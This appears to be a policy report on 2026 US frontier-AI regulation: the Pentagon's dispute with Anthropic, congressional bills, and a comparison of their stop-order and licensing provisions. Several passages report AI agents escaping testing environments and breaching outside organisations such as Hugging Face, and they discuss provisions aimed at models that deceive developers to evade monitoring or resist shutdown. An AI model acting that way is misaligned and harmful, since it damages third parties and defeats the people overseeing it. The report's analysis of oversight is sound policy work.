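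Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says such requests are generally unlikely to succeed, but gives this one better odds because of the dissent and the conflicting California ruling. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) says the court will probably rehear the case. The court doesn't seem to have ruled on the request by early December.

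The designation under the 2018 act therefore still applies, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban. According to Mondaq's article, contractors must remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. This requirement covers work on the government contract, and lawyers will have to settle case by case whether it also covers a contractor's general office software.

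### Severe pressure, but for fewer limits

Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full set of measures could have reduced its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times the agreement's annual value, and the government did not rebut this estimate in court. Most of the additional loss would have come from customers that also sell to the military and would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

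Much of this pressure depended on a ban that a court has since found unlawful. A procurement rule that covered only the Pentagon's own contracts would put far less pressure on a large developer. Anthropic still says the exclusion has cost it billions in lost business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller developer with mostly defense customers might not have survived the same exclusion.

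The Pentagon used this pressure to remove limits. Anthropic said its product was not reliable enough for one purpose, and the government wanted the right to use it anyway. In an ordinary licensing dispute, the company claims its product is safe and officials doubt it. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms still ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, so companies that made weapons could not depend on Claude. He did not claim that Claude was unsafe for the public.

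This follows from the Pentagon's position as a buyer. It tests whether a model will fail on the battlefield or leak secrets because those problems would harm it directly, but it would suffer little if a criminal used the public version of the same model against a hospital. A licensing office would have the opposite priorities. Michael's double role as negotiator and risk assessor is another reason to keep such an office separate from the agencies that want to use the models.

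A later defense secretary could use the same power to demand more safety. The appeals court's reading of the 2018 act doesn't require malice, so the Pentagon might exclude a developer because attackers could easily hijack its model or steal its weights. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes the ruling as a possible expansion of the act from hostile suppliers to domestic ones whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that officials could use the act more aggressively against contractors they dislike.

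### What procurement can't reach

A developer can decline to sell to the Pentagon, as Anthropic in effect did when it refused the new terms and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Developers with few defense customers have less to lose by refusing, and foreign developers and those that give their models away may have nothing to lose. Procurement therefore has the least influence over some of the models that would be hardest to control after release.

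A purchasing rule also takes effect too late, because it applies to what a supplier delivers. Larkfield could train Heron, test it on badly secured computers and release it to consumers before seeking a defense contract. The Pentagon would have no say over those steps unless it set conditions for doing business that covered the whole company, as a facility clearance partly does. Even then, Larkfield could wait until after a risky training run to apply.

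The designation did not stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5 to the public three months later. Taking the model offline required export controls.

Contract terms also change with the people in office. Hegseth introduced the "any lawful use" requirement by memorandum, and his successor could withdraw it the same way. A developer that expects this may comply only on paper, or wait for the next administration. Section 1513 should last longer because only Congress can repeal it, although the Pentagon will decide how demanding the framework is. Democrats have promised to oversee the Pentagon's contracting closely in the new Congress, which could add or remove conditions.

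So far, events have matched the prediction that suppliers would accept or fight the Pentagon's terms while other developers released models as before. OpenAI accepted the terms and Anthropic fought them. No developer without defense business seems to have held back a model to satisfy the Pentagon, and Congress has not extended the Pentagon's conditions to the whole industry.

Procurement might still help licensing indirectly by developing the people and methods a licensing office would need. If section 1513 produces a workable standard for protecting model weights, along with assessors who can check compliance, Congress could later require every frontier developer to meet it. A license based on that standard would cover theft and tampering, but officials would still need a separate test for whether a well-protected model is safe to release, and the Pentagon has little reason to develop one.

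## The AI incidents of 2026 and the response in Congress

The Commerce Department and the Pentagon acted against AI developers in 2026 under existing laws. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into another company, and Congress had written no law for such an incident. Members introduced two bills within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, and by September the Senate's Republican leader was negotiating a third. No committee seems to have voted on any of them by early December.

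### What happened and how much harm it did

OpenAI agents that had been taking part in an internal test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

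On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and that harmful code from one model had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches, and another incident involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody has reported a death from any of these incidents.

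The harm was small by the standards legislators use for catastrophe. California's S.B. 53 and Anthropic's draft bill both define catastrophic risk using thresholds of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. No public estimate of the damage from a 2026 incident seems to come near $1 billion. But these definitions concern risk, so officials could argue that a minor breach revealed a much larger danger. For example, many companies build products on models they download from Hugging Face, and an attacker who tampered with those models could have done far more damage.

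The bills that followed might not have applied to the breach. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The risk might not have qualified as imminent, because the attack had ended a week before OpenAI determined that its agents had probably carried it out.

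The AI Kill Switch Act fits even less well. As Broadband Breakfast points out, it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI had not released the model involved, and the breach began inside a test. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they reached Hugging Face's computers, but the bill still wouldn't cover a model with no outside users. If the sponsors had written the bill mainly in response to this breach, they would probably have made sure it applied.

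### Which proposals came before the breach

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on June 4, five weeks before the attack. The draft is dated June 2, the day Trump signed his order on early access to new models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main frontier provisions as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. The draft would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years.

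Semafor reported that the sponsors wanted comments before formally introducing the bill. Its prospects were already poor. That week, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* described the chances of passing any AI bill in 2026 as shrinking by the day.

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The new bill included an emergency power to restrict models, which summaries of the June draft do not mention. The breach probably did not prompt this provision, because congressional staff could hardly have drafted it on the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) is dated that same day, July 21, and already sets out the power with hearings, appeals and fines of up to $10 million per violation per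 day.

Other influences fit the dates better. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes auditing, said in a statement archived by Capitol Releases that the July bill incorporated much of the feedback on the draft. According to its summary, the bill would also make the emergency power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That looks like a response to the Commerce Department's use of export law to take Fable 5 offline in June, though this is an inference from the wording.

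The breach did give the sponsors a new argument. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, said in a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that "just this week" an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. Obernolte gave more general reasons, such as clear rules for developers and American leadership, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

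The Stop Rogue AI Act is one of the mildest proposals and the one that cites the Hugging Face breach most directly. When Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the bill on September 9, they cited the breach as an example of AI systems launching attacks without anyone noticing. The bill would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents.

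On September 3, six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced the only bill here that clearly requires prior approval. The breach may have encouraged them, but Sanders had called in December 2025 for a halt to new data centres, so he already wanted to slow AI down.

| Proposal | First appeared | Connection with the incidents | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
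| Thune–Klobuchar bill | November 2023 | Predates them | Senators revived it in September 2026 and discussed a power to block models |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | September 2025 | Predates them | None known |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft June 4, bill July 23 | Draft predates them, one sponsor cites the breach | Emergency power by July, stricter outline in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 23 | Followed OpenAI's disclosure by two days | None known |
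| Sanders–Casar bill | September 3 | Followed the breach, but rests on a wider fear of superintelligence | None known |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | September 9 | Cites the breach | None known |

### The Senate talks in September

Before the breach became public, senators seem to have spent more time on other AI issues. Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz was considering a July 29 session on AI bills, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. The main package under discussion covered children's safety and copyright.

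By early September, Cruz was working on catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They were apparently prompted by a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade". *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a Semafor report that this was the senators' main motive. The breach probably also mattered, since people are more likely to believe a warning about uncontrollable AI after agents have escaped from a test.

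On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce a bill the following week. They were building on the 2023 Thune–Klobuchar bill, but WLRN reported that unnamed sources had told Politico the new drafts made companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms. The negotiators also wanted a power to block models.

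Two days later Dario Amodei called for slower development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Opponents of regulation used this as an argument against a law, although it should have helped the talks. On September 15, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He also said a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump had called the danger a "hoax" the day before.

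Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) shows that the bill had little support among other senior senators that day. Thune called the bill the right approach but did not know whether it would gain support. John Barrasso, his deputy, saw no solution that would reach a vote and cited the tight timetable. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly lunch. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

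Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. But the House had only that week left before a break that lasted until after the election. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the election was "essentially shut".

The same day, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts warranted a strong response. They demanded, at minimum, binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They wanted more examination of models before deployment but did not ask for licensing,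 even though the signatories included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has campaigned for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Senators therefore had little reason to think they had to offer licensing.

By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill, so a committee could take it up only after the election, in the "lame duck" session before the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said.

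Anthropic may have contributed to the delay. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* relays a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with the company had put the deal on hold. This is second-hand, but it would be consistent with Anthropic wanting a different law, since its own draft bill requires the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before halting a model.

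Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on the day the stall became public. Two weeks earlier, Johnson had said that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. The accord can't have caused the stall, but it made the stall easier to defend. Republicans who doubted the need for a law could now cite the accord instead, much as Congress could cite the NIH guidelines in the 1970s.

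### Promises and committee disputes after the election

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* The companies may refuse for now, but from January Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas.

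*US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (The Rio Times, 2026) names Cantwell as the expected chair of Senate Commerce. She has released principles that include independent audits before a model's release. These audits would become licensing only if a failed audit kept a model off the market. According to the National Law Review, Democrats disagree about licensing itself. One of their ideas is a federal charter for AI companies, modelled on bank charters, which would amount to a licence for the developer.

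The FRONTIER Act's clearest move towards stricter rules also came after the election. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. Her revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues. The outline came four months after the breach but only 16 days after the election, so her party's new majority probably explains the change better than the breach does. The drawback was that Obernolte had not agreed to the revision.

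Senate Democrats also disagreed over who should write the legislation. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI and withheld his endorsement for party leader. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for that post, supported a joint committee. But Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chairman, wanted to see details, and Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. Cruz thought taking AI away from his committee and others made "no sense".

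In the House, Jeffries had declined in October to rule out a select panel, but some incoming chairs lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on December 1, and he had not said which side he was on.

This dispute could affect licensing. A special Senate committee wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A single committee could likewise consider an AI licence as a whole, rather than splitting it among specialists in commerce, security and liability. But Congress would have to give that committee the power to send bills to the floor, which recent House select committees on climate and China lacked. Without that power, it could hold hearings for a year while the regular committees waited for its report.

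Two days after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups urged Schumer and Jeffries to give committee chairs only to members who would support binding rules, protect state laws and refuse money from the technology industry's political committees. Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, reported no reply from either leader.

AI safety will also have to compete with other inquiries for Congress's time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks promised inquiries, including ones into Nvidia's chip exports, Google's dealings with schools and surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security.

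### Attempts to pass a bill before January

Republicans had a reason to act before they lost control of the committees. Obernolte hoped House Republicans would approve the summer's bill before January 3, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The version it describes would give CAISI a statutory basis and $100 million a year. But Trahan was rewriting her side of the deal, so Obernolte could no longer count on Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats could expect better terms if they waited a few weeks.

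Ted Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, was an exception. He told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that Congress could pass the AI Kill Switch Act in the lame-duck session. By late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

Restrictions on chip exports advanced faster than the AI safety bills. A scandal over Nvidia and China broke on October 29, and within about a month both Johnson and Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, Lau and colleagues reported. Several chip bills already existed, they could be attached to a defense bill that Congress passes nearly every year, and both parties distrust China. The AI safety bills had also been written by July, but there was no similar bill to attach them to and no agreement on state law. Neither party's House leader had made passing one of them a priority before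 the election.

### What the incidents changed

Congress clearly paid more attention to loss of control. Senate discussion centred on children and copyright in July but turned to catastrophic risk in September, and more than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry and government to find out why and advise Congress. It is hard to say how much of this the breach caused, because the Anthropic resignation, the executives' calls for a slowdown and the election all followed within four months.

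There were also new sponsors from both parties. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Lieu and now co-chairs the caucus, and Lawler joined Gottheimer. Their support helps advocates of regulation because Senate rules usually require votes from both parties. But neither their bills nor the FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican sponsors, would make developers get a licence.

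The evidence is weaker that the incidents strengthened the proposed tools. Stop orders became the usual demand by the autumn, and even Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for the government to have the power to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. But the stop order in the FRONTIER Act probably predates public knowledge of OpenAI's role. The incidents also did not settle the dispute over state laws or change Trump's position.

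The earlier prediction that a major incident would bring hearings or bills within three months came true in two days. The prediction was easy to fulfill, because members of Congress can introduce a bill with almost no effort.

### Whether a deadlier event would be different

Deaths would make some arguments against regulation much harder to sustain. Johnson was able to suggest in September that companies should regulate themselves, partly because there was no grieving family to contradict him. A small number of deaths might be enough to prompt a law, as happened after the anthrax letters. But the Deepwater Horizon blowout and the Texas fertiliser depot explosion each killed more people than the letters did, and neither led to a new licence.

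How the deaths happened would matter at least as much. Suppose Larkfield is testing its unreleased model Heron, and Heron escapes and disables a hospital's computers, killing three patients. A rule requiring approval before public release would not have prevented this, because Larkfield had not sought to release Heron. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover the incident either. This kind of disaster would strengthen the case for the Sanders–Casar bill, which would do more than the other main proposals to control development itself. Congress could still choose a narrower rule on how companies isolate models during tests.

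If a criminal instead used the public version of Heron to attack the hospital, supporters of approval before release would have a simpler case, because they could ask why Larkfield had been free to sell the model. Larkfield would answer that the criminal could have used another model, and investigators might need months to find out whether that was true.

In either case, officials could restrict Heron long before Congress acted, as they did with Fable 5, which could ease the pressure for a statute.

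### How a weak response could affect the next one

Congress has responded weakly to AI before. Schumer's closed forums in 2023 led to a report that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years, but Hickok and Rotenberg complain that it contained little about guardrails. In 2026 Hickenlooper was using that record to press both candidates for party leader. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said. Such a record can make another weak response more embarrassing, at least for a party that has just promised to do better.

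The unfinished bills of 2026 expire with the Congress on January 3, but sponsors can reintroduce the same texts, and staff have already argued over thresholds, appeals and penalties. Most of that work went into stop orders, audits and reporting, so those options would be the quickest to pass after another incident, which puts licensing at a disadvantage.

The White House accord could strengthen or weaken the case for licensing. If its signatories avoid serious incidents, opponents of a statute will say that self-policing works. If one of them has a serious breach after hiring its auditor, supporters of regulation will be able to say that the voluntary approach was tried and failed, as critics could say of the steamboat law of 1838.

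Repeated incidents without deaths might also make people less alarmed by each new one. With reports due within 48 hours, Congress would learn of more breaches, most of them probably minor, and members would have to decide which deserved a hearing. If they treated every report as a crisis, the public could lose interest before a serious incident occurred.

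## What the bills before Congress would require

Of the frontier AI bills introduced in Congress by early December 2026, only the Sanders–Casar bill would clearly require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Most of the others would require disclosure or outside checks, or let officials stop a model they find dangerous. Several rival proposals are still drafts or outlines. Outlines are hard to place on the scale from disclosure to a ban because they often omit who must prove what and how a company can appeal.

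### The proposals side by side

The tables list the proposals roughly from mildest to strictest. Several use a threshold of 10^26 computing operations to train a model. OpenAI probably used about a fifth of that to train GPT-4, released in 2023. "Unclear" marks points that published descriptions leave open.

| Proposal | Status | Who is covered | Who decides | What must be shown | Who must show it |
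|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's SAFE AI Act | Outline, July 2026 | Unclear | NIST would lead the testing | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Bill, September 2025 | Anyone who builds or substantially modifies a system above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | That the developer takes part in testing | Developer |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, July 2026 | Systems that a company offers to others | Homeland Security secretary | That a system caused a catastrophic incident | Government |
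| Anthropic's draft | Private draft, November 2026 | Developers of very large models that also pass a revenue or spending threshold | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people | Government |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, July 2026, with revisions outlined in November | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for large ones | Commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Government |
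| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Unpublished drafts, September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear for blocking a model | Unclear |
| Jayapal's charter | Framework | AI companies | Unclear | Unclear | Probably the company |
| Sanders–Casar | Bill, September 2026 | Advanced AI, with a ban on superintelligence | A new cabinet-level agency | Compliance with rules the agency would write | Developer |

The second table covers the proposals for which at least one of the remaining points is known.

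| Proposal | Penalty | Review by courts | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | At least $1 million a day | No special clause, so ordinary rules apply | No clause |
| Anthropic's draft | Unclear | A judge decides before the model stops | Overrides some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to $10 million per violation per day for defying a stop order, and prison if wilful | Mostly after a final order | Bars "new substantive obligations" in three areas, though the revisions would let stricter state laws stand |
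| Sanders–Casar | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies | Unclear | Unclear |

### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would force developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before they reach the market. That is broadly right, but it could easily be misread as saying that the models must pass.

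The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over what the department asks for, which can include code, training data and weights. Anyone who deployed a system without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so the developer could release the model even if the report identified serious risks.

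The bill doesn't make clear whether tests must finish before a model is released. It tells the department to "offer" testing and doesn't define what it means to participate. A developer that has handed over its weights could argue that it has participated, while the department could reply that participation requires the test to have taken place. If the department won that argument, a backlog of tests would delay releases, and the programme would start to resemble an approval requirement.

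The bill has no minimum for revenue or spending, so it covers more developers than the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties do. A small company that substantially modified an open model above the threshold would have to take part. The bill's duties begin once a developer takes steps to start a training run.

The testing is mainly meant to inform a later law. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including "licensing requirements". The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In several of the historical cases, a weak first law came before a strict one, so this bill could help lead to licensing even though its own duties are modest. But Congress could ignore the recommendations.

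### What the FRONTIER Act would license

The FRONTIER Act would create a licence, but for evaluators rather than developers. Under the bill's July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license "independent verification organizations", which would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of their methods. The only developers required to hire one would be those that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

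The evaluator would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks. This standard is hard to apply because an evaluator might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a disastrous cyberattack, and the bill doesn't specify how. Each evaluator would propose its own methods, subject to the Under Secretary's approval.

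Evaluators would report at least every six months. When an evaluator finds a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the evaluator would then have a week to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. The Under Secretary would receive the developer's response and the evaluator's opinion within 30 days of the original report. A developer that refuses to hire an evaluator, withholds records or misses a deadline could be fined up to $1 million a day. But the bill sets no express penalty for rejecting the evaluator's advice, and it does not require the evaluator to examine a model before its public release.

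The Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That should discourage evaluators from being lenient with clients. It might also encourage them to report every small doubt, which would make serious warnings harder to spot.

Another clause comes closer to licensing by requiring large developers to register, in a system much like the radio licences of 1912. A large developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. The statement covers only matters such as the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds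 to refuse a complete one.

The bill comes closest to prior restraint in how it enforces developers' own safety policies. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide whether to release a model. If a framework ruled out releasing models with a certain hacking ability, releasing one anyway would break federal law, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction. This would give developers a reason to write loose frameworks. How loose they could be would depend on the minimum requirements the Under Secretary would set.

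Much of this would take effect slowly. The Commerce Department would have six months to write the rules for licensing evaluators, and developers would have a year to hire one after the first suitable evaluator got its licence. If the bill became law in mid-2027, compulsory evaluations would probably begin in 2029. The stop-order power has no such delay, so officials could halt models well before there were licensed evaluators to advise them.

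The thresholds could also become outdated. The Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lets the Energy Secretary propose a broader or narrower definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

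Anthropic's June framework would use different financial thresholds. Baker Botts describes them as more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. Either is enough, so the framework would cover a laboratory that spends billions on research before it sells anything. The FRONTIER Act would exempt the same laboratory from the audit and the evaluator, but the laboratory would still have to publish a report on each new model and could receive a stop order.

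The July bill is narrower than the June draft in at least one respect. The draft on the House website counted "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident, which would arguably have covered the jailbreak of Fable 5. The July text drops this category but adds cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Representative Trahan's November revisions would expand incident reporting again, but she had not released a full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast.

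### Stop orders and the burden of proof

The commerce secretary's emergency power under the FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use as well as release, so officials could act before a model reached the public.

The secretary would usually begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would expire within 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, though the secretary could renew it by making new findings.

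At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The secretary also makes the final determination, which weakens this protection for the developer. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it. The court could then set the final order aside only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days in June, and a similar suspension under this bill could end before a court could hear most legal objections.

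Anthropic's draft would involve a judge from the start, so a neutral party would decide before the developer lost any sales. Going to court first could cause delays in an emergency, though federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent danger, the same limit as in the FRONTIER Act.

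Both texts would restrict other officials. The FRONTIER Act would bind even the president, but its limit applies only when the government acts wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited a lesser danger, such as foreign access to a useful hacking tool, might still be able to use export law. The government could then face fewer procedural limits when its safety case was weaker. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, which might close this gap if the final wording were equally broad.

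The AI Kill Switch Act would apply at a later stage. Crowell & Moring describes two main provisions: a duty to keep the technical ability to shut a system down, and a power for the Homeland Security secretary to order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The duty could matter more, because it might make it unlawful for some companies to publish weights at all, depending on how the bill defines a covered system. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers but not one whose weights others have downloaded.

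The Senate negotiators' drafts reportedly combined a power to block models with a legal duty on developers to reduce the harm their models cause. Courts usually enforce this kind of duty after harm has occurred, by asking whether the company took proper precautions, and a company that didn't may have to pay. The duty would give developers a reason to hold back a risky model without requiring them to get permission to release one. The blocking power would be a stop order if officials had to justify each use, but no published text settles whether they would.

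### Approval, charters and bans

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. The bill would therefore start as a temporary ban and then become a licensing system.

Their summary gives no deadline for the agency. If Congress underfunded it or a president refused to staff it, the pause would continue. Developers would then have a strong reason to lobby for the agency's budget, as drug companies eventually did for faster FDA reviews, and an even stronger reason to lobby for repeal.

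The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and its scope would depend on how the bill defines the term. The sponsors' summary covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring lists more specific criteria from the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. If any one of these were enough, the bill might outlaw models that companies already sell. The sponsors may intend the criteria to apply together, but developers would want the bill to say so explicitly because they could face up to 20 years in prison.

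Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, reportedly plans a narrower bill. It would forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning they can design more capable successors, until federal safeguards were in place. It would also impose criminal penalties on company employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has a framework that would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement and set up an independent safety agency.

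Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would rely on a federal charter for AI companies. A federal regulator must approve a national bank's charter before the bank can open, and can inspect the bank afterwards, but the bank doesn't need permission for each loan. If an AI charter worked the same way, a company would have to prove its fitness once and then keep to the charter's conditions. How strict the charter was would depend on whether those conditions included approval of individual models.

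Two proposals share the name "SAFE AI Act," and it is unclear how closely they are related. One is an outline from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. The other, part of Senator Warner's July framework, would set up a NIST-led process to test and verify models and would ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls. "Verify" could mean anything from publishing a test result to certifying a model as safe. Warner's version would amount to prior approval only if it kept models off the market until NIST had verified them.

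### Whether Heron could be released

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, trained its model Heron with three times the threshold amount of computing power. Over three years Larkfield has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI, so it counts as a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act. Its evaluators find that Heron can break into well-defended networks without human help. They don't know of anyone who plans to use it for an attack.

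Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Larkfield could release Heron once it had met its duties to the testing programme. It might have to give the Energy Department Heron's weights, and the department might conclude that Heron was the most dangerous model it had ever tested. That conclusion would go into the report and perhaps into the department's advice to Congress, but it would not stop the release.

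Larkfield could also release Heron under the AI Kill Switch Act, as long as it kept a way to shut the model down. The Homeland Security secretary could issue an order only after Heron had caused a catastrophic incident.

The FRONTIER Act would probably allow the release too. Larkfield would have to publish its risk assessments and their results by the day of release, though it could redact details that would help attackers. The release would also have to comply with Larkfield's own framework. Larkfield's licensed evaluator could tell officials if it thought the safeguards were inadequate, but it could not veto the release.

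The doubt comes from the definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material danger of very serious harm, so the danger has to be present or impending, but perhaps the harm doesn't. The commerce secretary could argue that Heron creates a present danger from the day strangers can use it, even if no attack is impending. Larkfield would answer that this reading makes every catastrophic risk imminent as soon as a model exists, so the word "imminent" would be redundant. Larkfield seems to have the better argument, but it might have to wait about six weeks to make it in court, with Heron off the market in the meantime.

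Larkfield might also argue that a rival's model already offers the same help, but the bill gives this defence less weight than it should. It exempts information that is publicly available in similar form, unless the source is another general-purpose AI model. Officials could therefore hold back Heron for providing information that anyone could get from Kimi K3.

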